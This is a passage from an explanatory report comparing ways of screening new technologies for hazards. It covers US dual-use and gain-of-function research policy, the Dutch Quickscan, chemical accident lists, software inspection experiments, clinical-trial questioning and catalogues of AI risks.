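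| 3 | Spends money or operates equipment | Limits on spending and quantities, alarms to staff, and human approval of unfamiliar jobs |

The restaurant chatbot would start at Level 2 and probably stay there. The laboratory's agent would start at Level 3. If it ran only a fixed menu of water tests for known customers, the committee might drop the approval requirement for unfamiliar jobs, since there wouldn't be any. If it accepted any order from any stranger, the committee might require a person to read every order. This method gives the two systems different precautions from the start, whereas the Australian questions flag both with the same "yes". A use that fits no level should go to the full committee. If the committee can't classify it, the company would have to find an outside body to do so, as NIH does for biosafety committees.

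The classification would be less reliable than the biologists' list. Risk groups are based on long experience of who got ill and whether treatment worked, and a bacterium behaves much the same across laboratories, whereas a vendor can change an AI model overnight. NIH's draft requires fresh approval for any change that could affect the original assessment, and a new review within three years. An AI committee could likewise require fresh approval for every major model update, but three years would be far too long between reviews.

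The committee would also need the power to withhold approval until the safeguards are in place, and to withdraw it if somebody removes them. An IBC's authority rests on NIH's funding rules. A company's committee might instead control the agent's passwords and purchasing account, so that the laboratory's managers couldn't switch the agent on without the committee's agreement.

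## From listed pathogens to outcomes: dual-use research policy

Biosafety committees mainly look for ways an experiment could hurt people by accident. Some experiments are also dangerous when they succeed, because somebody else could use the results to do harm. Officials call such work *dual-use research*, and they call the part that worries them most *dual-use research of concern* (DURC). From 2012, the United States government used a list of disease agents to identify DURC. In 2026, the government stopped naming agents and began to define dangerous work by its outcomes.

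### Fifteen agents and seven effects

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), a project counted as DURC only if it passed three tests:

1. It involved at least one of 15 agents and toxins, among them the causes of anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola.
2. It had, aimed for or was reasonably likely to have at least one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment.
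3. It fitted the definition of DURC, which meant that somebody could directly misapply the results to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences".

Federal agencies had to apply these tests to the research they funded. From September 2015, a second policy required universities and other institutions to do the initial review, and their scientists had to report any work that might qualify.

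The first test is easy to apply. Scientists know what is in their freezers, and anyone with none of the 15 agents could stop there. Simple software could also apply it, for example by checking every order that reaches the contract laboratory's AI agent against the 15 names. The second test takes more thought, because someone must predict what an experiment will do. The third is closer to an open question, since the reviewer has to imagine how a stranger might misuse the results.

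When the government consulted on the second policy, one commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing all research with any of the seven effects. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains that the government declined because many institutions had never reviewed research for misuse, and it wanted to start with a small, well-defined set of projects. Of the 18 comments on widening the scope, 11 were for keeping it as proposed or narrowing it. The final policy also excluded weakened strains of the 15 agents.

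### Three experiments outside the list

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus more deadly. They had altered it to try to make mice infertile, as a form of pest control. Instead, it killed mice with a natural resistance to mousepox, including some the team had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the result suggested that somebody might be able to make smallpox more dangerous in the same way.

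The United States had no policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) at the time of the mousepox experiment. Had the 2012 policy existed, the result would have matched one of its seven effects, because the altered virus overcame a vaccine. But the policy still would not have covered the work, because its list of pathogens included smallpox but not mousepox, and because the work was done in Australia without American funding.

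The second case is the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is probably extinct in the wild. Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published it in 2018. They wanted a better smallpox vaccine, but critics worried that the paper would help somebody recreate smallpox. Horsepox wasn't on the list. One of the seven effects was recreating an extinct agent, but only if that agent was on the list, so the work didn't meet the second test either. The team worked in Canada, and Lederman's company, Tonix, paid for the research.

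In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, the original strain and a milder one. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of infected mice, while the original strain killed all of the mice it infected and the milder variant killed none. The university's biosafety committee had approved the experiment. Officials at NIH said the researchers should have told them beforehand, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiment with its own money.

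That argument was about a separate 2017 framework for viruses that could cause pandemics. The DURC policy required an American university with federal life-science funding to review all its work on the 15 agents, whoever paid for it. The study was outside the policy only because this coronavirus wasn't one of the 15.

| | Mousepox | Horsepox | Boston coronavirus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the list? | No | No | No |
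| One of the seven effects? | Yes | No, because the agent wasn't listed | Arguably |
| Source of funds | Australian | Private company | University, though the federal share was disputed |
| Country | Australia | Canada | United States |
| Reasons it was out of scope | List, funding and country | List, funding and country | List |

These cases became famous because they caused alarm, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the list missed dangerous work. None is known to have harmed anyone, and scientists still disagree about how dangerous they were. A longer list would have covered only the Boston study. Covering the other two would have required a policy that applied to foreign laboratories without American funding.

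### Longer lists in 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced both DURC policies and the 2017 framework with a single system with two categories.

Category 1 kept the old structure. As Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* explains, a project fell under it only if it involved both an agent from one list and an outcome from another. But the agent list was much longer. It included the *select agents*, whose possession federal law already restricts, along with the biosafety rules' Risk Group 4 agents and most of their Risk Group 3 agents. The government exempted some Risk Group 3 agents, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium.

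Category 2 covered any pathogen that scientists might reasonably expect to turn into one with pandemic potential, whether or not it was on a list. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* defines a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease. The Boston researchers would at least have had to consider whether their hybrid met this definition.

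Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such work, gave the policy an A minus. He found it "a lot clearer and more specific" than what came before, but was disappointed that the public would get little detail about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

Institutions then had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Institutions had already written plans and procedures for the old version, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes, and they waited well over a year for the new one.

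### Seven outcomes, any agent

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. It ends federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which it defines by seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it, or vaccines against it
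3. making it resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect
4. making it hardier, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct

The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a collapse in farm exports. These can include an *information hazard*, meaning knowledge that someone could use to cause harm.

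The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects from 2012. The main change is that the policy replaces the list of 15 agents with a definition, which covers any microorganism, or component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food, damage equipment or degrade natural resources. This includes bread mould, but an experiment on mould would have to stop only if it also involved one of the seven outcomes and a serious consequence.

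Two smaller changes also widen the scope. The second effect in the 2012 policy excluded work with a clinical or agricultural justification, but the new wording drops this exception. Under a footnote, reviewers are instead to weigh the possible benefit of medical countermeasures against the harm. The seventh outcome now covers any extinct agent, which would include horsepox.

The seven outcomes are still a list, although the drafters call this "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The list should go out of date more slowly than a list of pathogens, because new microbes can spread or resist drugs just as old ones can. HAZOP's guide words go out of date slowly for the same reason. But one new hazard, *mirror organisms*, already fitted the list badly. Nobody has yet made these organisms, which would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural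 life, and some scientists fear that immune systems couldn't fight them. Making one doesn't obviously make an existing agent more harmful, so the drafters added a footnote to put mirror organisms under the first outcome.

Under the new policy, the mousepox and horsepox experiments both match one of the seven outcomes, but a ban on American funding wouldn't reach Australian scientists or a Canadian laboratory with a private sponsor. The Boston researchers would have had to check their plans against those outcomes. If their work qualified and the university paid for it, the university would have had to report it to its main federal funder, but the funding ban wouldn't have stopped it. The contract laboratory with the AI agent, if it has no federal money, is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight.

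### Who finds the work and who reviews it

The scientist who runs a project makes the first decision. The process for a new proposal is:

1. Before applying for federal money, the scientist decides whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and signs a statement of the answer.
2. If it might, the scientist and a panel of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
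3. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
4. The funding agency checks the statements for proposals it is considering, and looks for risky work that scientists failed to flag.
5. The institution prepares a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the rules. A new national review board studies them and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
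6. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

In the first step, scientists must consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." This is a very broad open question, and the policy doesn't define epistemic risk.

Scientists also have to keep checking after the work begins. If a project unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The mousepox team would have needed this rule, because they didn't expect their result. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise such work can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

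The hardest judgement is about likelihood. A project with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes gets no federal money, while one that only has the potential for it can go ahead after review. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts, but doesn't define "substantial". Two careful scientists could agree that an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether the government should refuse to fund it or only review it.

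Agencies were supposed to issue guidance settling such questions within 120 days, by the second half of November, but none appears to have done so by early December 2026. The delay may continue, because another part of the policy gives departments 180 days, or until January, to issue their guidance.

### The argument over the change

One argument for the new policy is that the old one relied on a list of agents, which can't cover a virus that nobody has discovered or a harmless one that becomes dangerous in the laboratory. Reviewers who ask what an experiment could produce can at least consider both.

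Supporters also didn't trust funding agencies to judge the work they were paying for. According to Reason (2025), an earlier federal panel for the riskiest pathogen experiments reviewed only a handful and let nearly all of them proceed unchanged. Funding agencies chose which experiments the panel reviewed. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

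The review board is independent of any single agency, but the agencies jointly set it up, officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. Agencies also still do much of the sorting that determines which proposals reach the board. The clearer change is that the board can check projects that scientists declared harmless.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, also describes the policy as one clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Many scientists think it is less clear. Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, thinks nobody can tell how strict the new one will be and that agencies could end up applying it too loosely or too strictly, according to a *Science* report quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Researchers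 at Stanford and iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, have measured how much people who review such work agree.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Gronvall also objects that scientists often can't predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. This objection would apply to any definition based on outcomes, but not to a list of agents, because scientists know which agent they will use before they start.

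The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would hinder the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to raise safety standards abroad, but said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training at home instead of risking a ban on useful work. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products. But vaccine designers often need to know how a virus might escape immunity, and experiments to find out could match the second outcome.

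A scientist who fails to flag a banned project can lose five years of funding, while one who flags a harmless project loses some months of time. This difference should push scientists to flag more projects, which reduces misses. But they can also avoid both losses by choosing another topic, and a count of false alarms would not include the projects they never proposed.

### Forty paused projects

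The projects that NIH paused in 2025 give some idea of how many false alarms a broad definition can cause. After the executive order, the agency told grant holders to search their own work for dangerous gain-of-function research, and suspended the projects it identified. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report, reports that NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them involving tuberculosis. NIH has since paused at least several more. Its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, confirmed that the flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had its own rules in place, but gave no count.

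Critics regard the flags on the tuberculosis projects as obvious false alarms. The disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak. The 2024 policy had exempted the bacterium from its list. If all the tuberculosis projects were harmless, at least half of the 40 flags were wrong.

They may not all have been harmless. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and a strain that resisted every drug would be much worse than the ordinary one. Researchers who study how the bacterium becomes resistant may have to make resistant strains, which matches the third outcome exactly. Whether that is dangerous depends on the strain, the drug and the laboratory. The critics argue from what is generally true of the agent, and the government abandoned the agent list because such generalizations can mislead.

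The clearer mistakes involve some projects on antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes to fight infection. According to 虎嗅网, these projects didn't work directly with a pathogen. It is hard to see how they could make one more dangerous. If they used pieces of a virus, the fact that the definition includes components may help explain a similar mistake in future.

Even if all 40 pauses were mistakes, the false-alarm rate could still be low. If NIH was funding 4,000 harmless projects on infectious disease, for example, 40 mistaken pauses would be a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But each false alarm has paused the scientists' work for about a year or more.

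The pauses are also an imperfect test of the 2026 policy, because NIH made them under the executive order, before agencies had the final definitions or a review board. Nobody has published a count of dangerous projects that the search missed, so it is unknown whether accepting the false alarms made research any safer.

### The Dutch Quickscan

The Netherlands Biosecurity Office took a different approach, with a free website that helps scientists screen their own work. Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Use Quickscan*, describe 15 questions, each with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". They fall into three groups:

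| Group | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| The biological agent | 11 | Whether it is a high-risk pathogen, and whether the work could change how it spreads, causes disease, resists drugs or escapes detection |
| Knowledge and technology | 1 | Whether others could use the findings or methods for malicious purposes |
| Consequences of misuse | 3 | Possible harm to the environment, the economy and society |

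Most of the first group of Quickscan questions overlaps with the seven effects listed in the 2012 American policy. But that policy applied only to research that involved a listed agent, had a listed effect and met the definition, whereas a single "yes" or "unknown" on the Quickscan is a reason to talk to a safety adviser. The Quickscan therefore catches more risky research but also raises more false alarms. False alarms are easier to accept when a flag leads to a conversation rather than a loss of funding.

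The last four questions are closed in form, but answering them takes open-ended thinking. They can identify work that a list of dangerous pathogens would miss. Vennis and colleagues give the examples of yeast that makes opiates from sugar, which might help people produce heroin at home, and bacteria that break down metal, which somebody might use to destroy electronics.

Each question has an explanation and examples from published research. The horsepox paper appears under the question about knowledge and technology. Examples help scientists who have never thought about misuse, though they may also steer people towards hazards that are already well known.

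The "unknown" option suits experiments with unpredictable results. Before the mousepox experiment, the team might honestly have answered "no" when asked whether the virus could become more deadly. A more cautious scientist would have answered "unknown" and talked to an adviser. Scientists are also supposed to repeat the Quickscan when they get a surprising result, and before they publish.

To build the tool, the Dutch team collected questions and themes from 22 sources, including the American policy, guidance from several other countries and a student competition report. Biosecurity experts sorted them by theme, kept the most important and rewrote them as yes/no questions. A committee of researchers, safety officers and other specialists then commented on the wording and anything missing.

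That review checked whether the questions seemed sensible but didn't test whether they worked. Vennis and colleagues don't report giving the same project to several scientists to compare their answers, or trying the tool on projects that experts had already classified. They can't learn much from ordinary use either, because the website stores answers only on the user's computer. This protects sensitive research, but the Biosecurity Office can't count how many projects the tool flags.

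### Why institutions report so little

In 2014 the US government checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents, and Medical Xpress (2014) reported that only a handful met the criteria for special attention. Officials expected the number to stay small when institutions took over the reviews.

The count may be low because such research is rare. Most work on a dangerous agent aims to understand, detect or treat it, and doesn't make it more dangerous. The three tests also ruled out a great deal of research. Most biologists never handle any of the 15 agents, those who do may use weakened strains, and the remaining projects still had to match a listed effect and meet the definition. We would expect a low count even if everyone applied the tests perfectly.

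But the low count could also mean that screening missed cases. The first person to decide was the scientist whose project a "yes" would delay. Under the definition, that scientist could honestly answer "no" by doubting that a misuse would be "direct", that the threat would be "significant", or that anyone could "reasonably" expect it. Many scientists may not have thought about misuse at all. Vennis and colleagues write that awareness needs continuous attention and that practical instructions were largely lacking. They also note that debates about controversial papers often began only at publication, when the experiments were over. Fewer of these debates would have started so late if earlier screening had worked well.

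The number of reports doesn't show which explanation is right, because a laboratory with nothing to report and one that overlooked something both report nothing. Finding out requires checking the projects that scientists cleared. The 2026 policy lets the national board do this by auditing a random sample of up to 25 per cent of negative statements each year.

Suppose scientists file 1,000 negative statements and 10 of them are wrong. An audit of 250 would include two or three of the wrong statements on average, and the chance of including none is about 6 per cent (0.75^10). A clean audit would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 10 statements were wrong, provided the auditors could recognise a wrong one. If only one statement was wrong, the audit would have a 75 per cent chance of leaving it out.

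## Which method catches hazards that nobody had listed

An audit of cleared projects finds only the mistakes that its auditors can recognise, and any test of a screening method has the same limit. Nobody knows how many hazards a new use of AI has, so nobody can directly measure what share of them a method catches. Researchers can wait for accidents and check which ones a list covered, or test methods on documents whose faults they already know. They can also estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between the hazards that separate reviewers find.

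### Estimating how many hazards remain

*Capture-recapture* is the standard way to estimate a total from the overlap between two samples. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

With hazards, two reviewers examine the same use separately. The first finds n₁ hazards, the second finds n₂, and m hazards appear on both lists. If the second reviewer's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the first reviewer found a share m/n₂ of them, so the total is

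N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer lists 12 hazards for the contract laboratory's agent, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 60 per cent of the second's hazards. If the first reviewer's 12 are also 60 per cent of all the hazards, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different hazards (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 are on neither list.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more match would lower it to 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24. Whether two entries match is also often a matter of opinion. For example, "a customer hides instructions in an order" and "the agent reveals another customer's results" could be two hazards, or one hazard and its consequence.

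A worse problem is that reviewers tend to think alike. If both had prepared by reading the same database of incidents, 9 of their hazards might match instead of 6. The formula would then give a total of 13, the same number they had found, and the review would look complete. Hazards that neither reviewer can think of don't affect the estimate. If there are 10 more hazards that only a specialist in language models would notice, two chemists will still get an estimate of about 20. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

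The estimate can also be too high. A chemist and a security engineer who look for different things might have only 2 hazards in common, which gives an estimate of 60. That is probably far too high, but the small overlap suggests that a third reviewer would find more hazards. A large overlap is reassuring only when the reviewers have different backgrounds and wrote their lists before talking to each other.

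### Accidents with unlisted chemicals

Accident records avoid some of this guesswork, because the hazards in them were real. The best example is *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a review by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. It covers 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people.

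Over half of the incidents involved chemicals that the national process safety rules didn't cover. The workplace regulator, OSHA, listed 137 chemicals, but only 38 of them because they were highly reactive. It took those 38 from a 1975 table of 325 substances, with ratings that the National Fire Protection Association had designed for emergency crews. Only 10 per cent of the incidents involved chemicals with one of the two highest ratings, while about 60 per cent involved chemicals that were unrated or rated as "no special hazard". The environmental regulator, EPA, had its own list, but it chose chemicals because they were toxic or flammable.

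One problem is that reactivity often depends not just on the substance but on the temperature, the quantity, the impurities and whatever else is in the tank. Combinations of incompatible chemicals caused 36 per cent of the incidents, and a list of individual chemicals can't show which combinations are dangerous. The 325 substances in the old table alone form 52,650 pairs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that lists of chemicals are "an inadequate approach" to regulating reactive hazards.

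The review shows that the list missed a great many serious hazards, but the figure of over half isn't the list's miss rate. Plants that use listed chemicals have to take precautions, and if the precautions work, those chemicals will cause fewer accidents and the list will look worse than it is. Unlisted chemicals are also far more numerous, so we would expect them to be involved in many accidents even if each were fairly safe.

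The same review found that over 90 per cent of the incidents involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. Since over half involved unlisted chemicals, at least 40 per cent must have involved hazards that were missing from the rules but present in the literature. Most of the unlisted hazards were therefore already known, and somebody at the plant who asked what could go wrong could have looked them up.

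Only a fifth of the incident records, or about 33, included any information about causes. In more than 60 per cent of those, the recorded causes included poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards. The companies that investigators surveyed generally didn't use the available reference works and software. The rules required covered plants to carry out a hazard analysis, but didn't explicitly require them to consider chemical reactions.

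The investigators wanted companies to ask more specific questions in every hazard analysis: how fast heat or gas could build up, at what temperature the materials would decompose, and what a contaminant might do. They also wanted companies to consult several sources of information. Unlike an entry for one chemical, these questions apply to chemicals and mixtures that nobody has listed.

The list was slow to change. OSHA and EPA recommended considering more reactive chemicals after investigating a fatal explosion in 1995, but by 2002 neither had changed its rules to cover them better. Years later, an unlisted reactive chemical exploded while the company Optima was drying it. Primatech reports that neither agency's rules covered the process, and that the Chemical Safety Board thinks this gap contributed to the accident. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board reissues call for stronger process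 safety management standards* reports that the Board's recommendations were still pending.

### Why people don't notice what a list leaves out

An old psychology experiment suggests that putting "anything else?" at the end of a list, the easiest way to repair its gaps, won't do much. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the ways a system could fail, such as the reasons a car might not start. Some people saw a full diagram and others saw one with whole branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have put more of the probability under "other problems", but people were "quite insensitive" to the omissions.

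This fits the election survey in which few voters gave answers outside the options they had just heard. A tidy list looks complete, so a reviewer who reaches "anything else?" has little reason to think anything is missing. Asking the open question before the reviewer sees the list avoids this problem.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when they saw it split in two. A form with four questions on privacy and one on physical injury may therefore make privacy seem the bigger risk, even if its author divided privacy into four questions only for convenience.

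The participants were judging how likely various failures were, not searching for hazards. So the experiment shows that people overlook a gap in a list, but not that they would fail to fill it if asked to search.

### Three ways to look for faults in software

Software engineers have tested searching directly. Before programmers write a large system, reviewers often inspect the *requirements specification*, a document that sets out what the software must do. In Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 48 graduate students in teams of three inspected such documents using one of three methods:

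- *Ad hoc*: reviewers got a general classification of faults and no other help.
- *Checklist*: reviewers also got detailed questions, which the researchers had collected from industrial checklists.
- *Scenario*: each reviewer followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions, and left the other classes to teammates.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. Each team spent up to two hours per document on detection. One document described a car's cruise control and had 26 known faults, and the other described a water-level monitor and had 42. On average, teams found these shares of the known faults:

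| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenario | 51% | 38% |

The checklist did no better than giving people almost no guidance, and among the professionals it did significantly worse. Scenarios did best, although Porter and Votta estimate that they covered only about half the faults that the checklist did. Their explanation is that three people with the same broad instructions find and miss many of the same faults, while giving each person a separate job spreads the effort.

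The checklist method also used open questions, so this result doesn't show that such questions work better than lists. Porter and Votta give the example of a checklist question about what the system does when data arrive faster than it can process them. A HAZOP team asks nearly the same question when it applies the guide word "more" to a signal. The scenarios added a procedure for answering such questions and made one person responsible for each kind.

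The professional results also come from only four inspections per method. The researchers compared how many faults each method caught but not how many false alarms it raised. "Known faults" means the faults that the researchers had found, so if a method was good at finding stranger ones, the comparison would not have shown it.

Other researchers haven't consistently reproduced the result. Lanubile and Visaggio's *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (1997) used the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. Ciolkowski's *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (2009) combined the experiments on a related method, in which each reviewer reads from the viewpoint of a different person who will depend on the document. For requirements documents, teams using this method did better than ad hoc teams but worse than teams with checklists.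 Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, a reason to be wary of experiments run by a method's inventors.

In *usage-based reading*, reviewers go through the ways people will use the software, starting with the most important. *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) reports that in the original experiment these reviewers were better than reviewers with checklists at finding the faults that matter most to users. For screening, that may matter more than finding more faults in total, because missing the poisonous gas is worse than missing 15 ways for the laboratory's agent to annoy customers.

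The finding that team meetings didn't help did survive replication. Each team's members worked alone, then met to combine their results. The professionals first noticed 5.0 per cent of the faults at the meeting, but failed to record another 6.7 per cent that one of them had found alone. Among students, the gain was 3.9 per cent and the loss 7.2 per cent. Lanubile and Visaggio also found that meetings brought no improvement.

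This result may apply less to HAZOP, which relies on meetings, because the software teams consisted of people with similar training, whereas one member of a HAZOP team may supply a cause that the others couldn't. An easy precaution in either case is for everyone to write down hazards alone first, and for the recorder to keep every entry until somebody gives a reason to drop it.

### Asking patients about side effects

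The largest body of evidence on open questions and lists comes from clinical trials. Researchers testing a drug can ask patients "how have you been feeling?" or read them a list of symptoms. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking, mostly these two.

Patients reported more problems when the questions were more specific. In the studies where the reviewers could calculate a ratio, the share of patients reporting at least one problem after an open question was between 0.12 and 0.64 times the share after a checklist. If 50 in 100 patients reported a problem on the checklist, between 6 and 32 would have reported one in answer to an open question.

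The evidence is mixed on whether people who are asked an open question mention the serious problems and leave out only the trivial ones. In six of the studies, an open question brought out the more severe or bothersome problems, and a later specific question added some milder ones. But in two others, some quite severe problems came up only in an interview, and further studies found no difference in the kind of problem reported. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a reviewer who is asked a vague question will mention even a catastrophic hazard.

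More reports don't necessarily mean better detection. An "adverse event" in a trial is anything bad that happens to a patient after taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused it, and many people would tick "headache" in any given week. Researchers need to know whether patients on the drug have more headaches than patients without it, and Allen and colleagues could not tell whether either method, open questions or checklists, is better at revealing such a difference. Checklists may have made patients more willing to say yes without making the trial better at separating harmful drugs from harmless ones.

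The patient has already had the stomach ache and needs only a reminder, whereas a reviewer looking at the laboratory's agent has to imagine something that hasn't happened. These studies are good evidence that reviewers should use a list for familiar hazards, because a list is an excellent reminder. They are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar hazards, because nobody can tick a symptom that isn't on the list. The review suggests that the two kinds of question may complement each other.

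### What a catalogue can do for a non-expert

Lists may also make up for missing expertise. In *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment with air traffic management professionals. Participants who knew little about security but had a catalogue of threats and protective measures identified threats and measures of the same quality as security experts without a catalogue.

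That result is impressive for a catalogue and should encourage organisations without AI safety specialists. But the groups differed in both expertise and use of the catalogue, so the comparison can't show how well the non-experts would have done without it. They may also have matched the experts on average without matching them on the threats missing from the catalogue.

Non-experts worried that a catalogue would be hard to navigate, especially if it was large and general. Experts valued it for common terminology and as a way to check that they hadn't missed anything, so they would presumably think through the hazards themselves before consulting it.

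*Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?* (Labunets, Paci and Massacci, 2015) compared a catalogue written for one industry with a general one in an experiment with 18 master's students. The students found the industry-specific catalogue easier to use and thought it more useful, but their results with it were no better. With 18 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

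### Vague questions and structured ones

In this research, "open question" covers two different things. Asking "How have you been feeling?" or "anything else?", like ad hoc reading, leaves people to decide where to look. A HAZOP prompt such as "what if this step happens late?" gives them a place to look but leaves the answer open. Nearly all the evidence against open questions concerns the first kind. Patients mention less when asked such questions, and ad hoc readers did worse than readers with a structured method in most of the software experiments.

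The evidence for structured questions is mixed. Scenarios beat checklists in their inventors' experiments but not in an independent replication, and a related method did worse than checklists when Ciolkowski combined the results of several studies. The chemical accidents suggest what structured questions could have caught, but nobody tested the questions on plants where the outcome was still unknown.

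None of these experiments measured novel hazards separately, which would be needed to settle the question. To do so, researchers could choose AI uses from a few years ago, including some that later caused harm in ways no list had described. One group of reviewers would get a hazard list from that time, another would get HAZOP-style questions, and a third would get the question "What could go wrong?" All three groups would see only what was known at the time. It would be hard to find reviewers who didn't already know the outcomes, but the researchers could use obscure cases and change the names.

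### How much the lists of AI risks cover

The closest AI counterpart to the chemical accident review is the European Commission's sorting of reported incidents. Many of the incidents in the AI Act's high-risk areas matched no listed use. The Act's list is a legal one, and lawmakers kept it short on purpose. Researchers who only want to describe risks have no such reason to keep their lists short, but those lists have large gaps too.

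As of a 2025 update, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,612 risks taken from 65 published classifications of AI risk and sorted under 24 headings. The most complete classification covered 19 of the 24 headings, and the average was 8.

Some headings appear in most of the documents and others hardly anywhere:

| Kind of risk | Share of documents that mention it |
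|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 5% |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% |

An organisation that relies on several lists gets less protection than it might expect, because the lists tend to cover the same hazards. If it picked five of these documents at random, the chance that all five left out discrimination would be less than 1 per cent (0.37^5), but the chance that all five left out interactions between AI systems would be about 77 per cent (0.95^5). Such interactions could well be a problem for the laboratory. If some of its customers use their own agents to place orders, two programs might keep answering each other with new orders and corrections until the storeroom is full.

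These coverage figures are a little unfair to individual documents, since many deal with only one field or kind of system. They are too generous in another way, because Slattery and colleagues built the 24 headings from the same literature, and a risk that every document overlooked wouldn't lower any document's score.

Merging the lists fills many of the gaps, but the merged list is too long to use for screening. Just reading its 1,612 risks at ten seconds each would take a reviewer about four and a half hours. A collection this size works better as a reference to search once a reviewer has a question, which is how the chemical companies should have used their handbooks.

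### Language models as hazard finders

A language model can read a long list in seconds, and it can also propose uses and hazards of its own. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *ExploreGen* (2024), asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to think of uses for facial recognition. The procedure was:

1. The researchers drew up 46 areas of life, such as education and social media. They took 40 from the EU AI Act and its amendments, and a group of eight colleagues thought of the rest.
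2. The model proposed uses in each area, stating the purpose, the capability involved, who would run the system and whom it would affect.
3. It labelled each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and the researchers dropped the unlikely ones.
4. With the text of the Act in front of it, the model classified each remaining use as prohibited, high-risk or lower-risk.

The proposals included 96 per cent of the uses the researchers had found in a literature review. An automated search of three million papers found no match for about 12 per cent of the proposals, including identifying illegal loggers and checking who enters protected natural areas. Compliance experts judged 94.5 per cent of the risk classifications correct.

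The researchers write that without the 46 areas from the first step, the model would have returned only the most common and best-known uses. People respond to vague questions in much the same way. The fixed list of places to look made the model's answers more varied, serving the same purpose as HAZOP's guide words.

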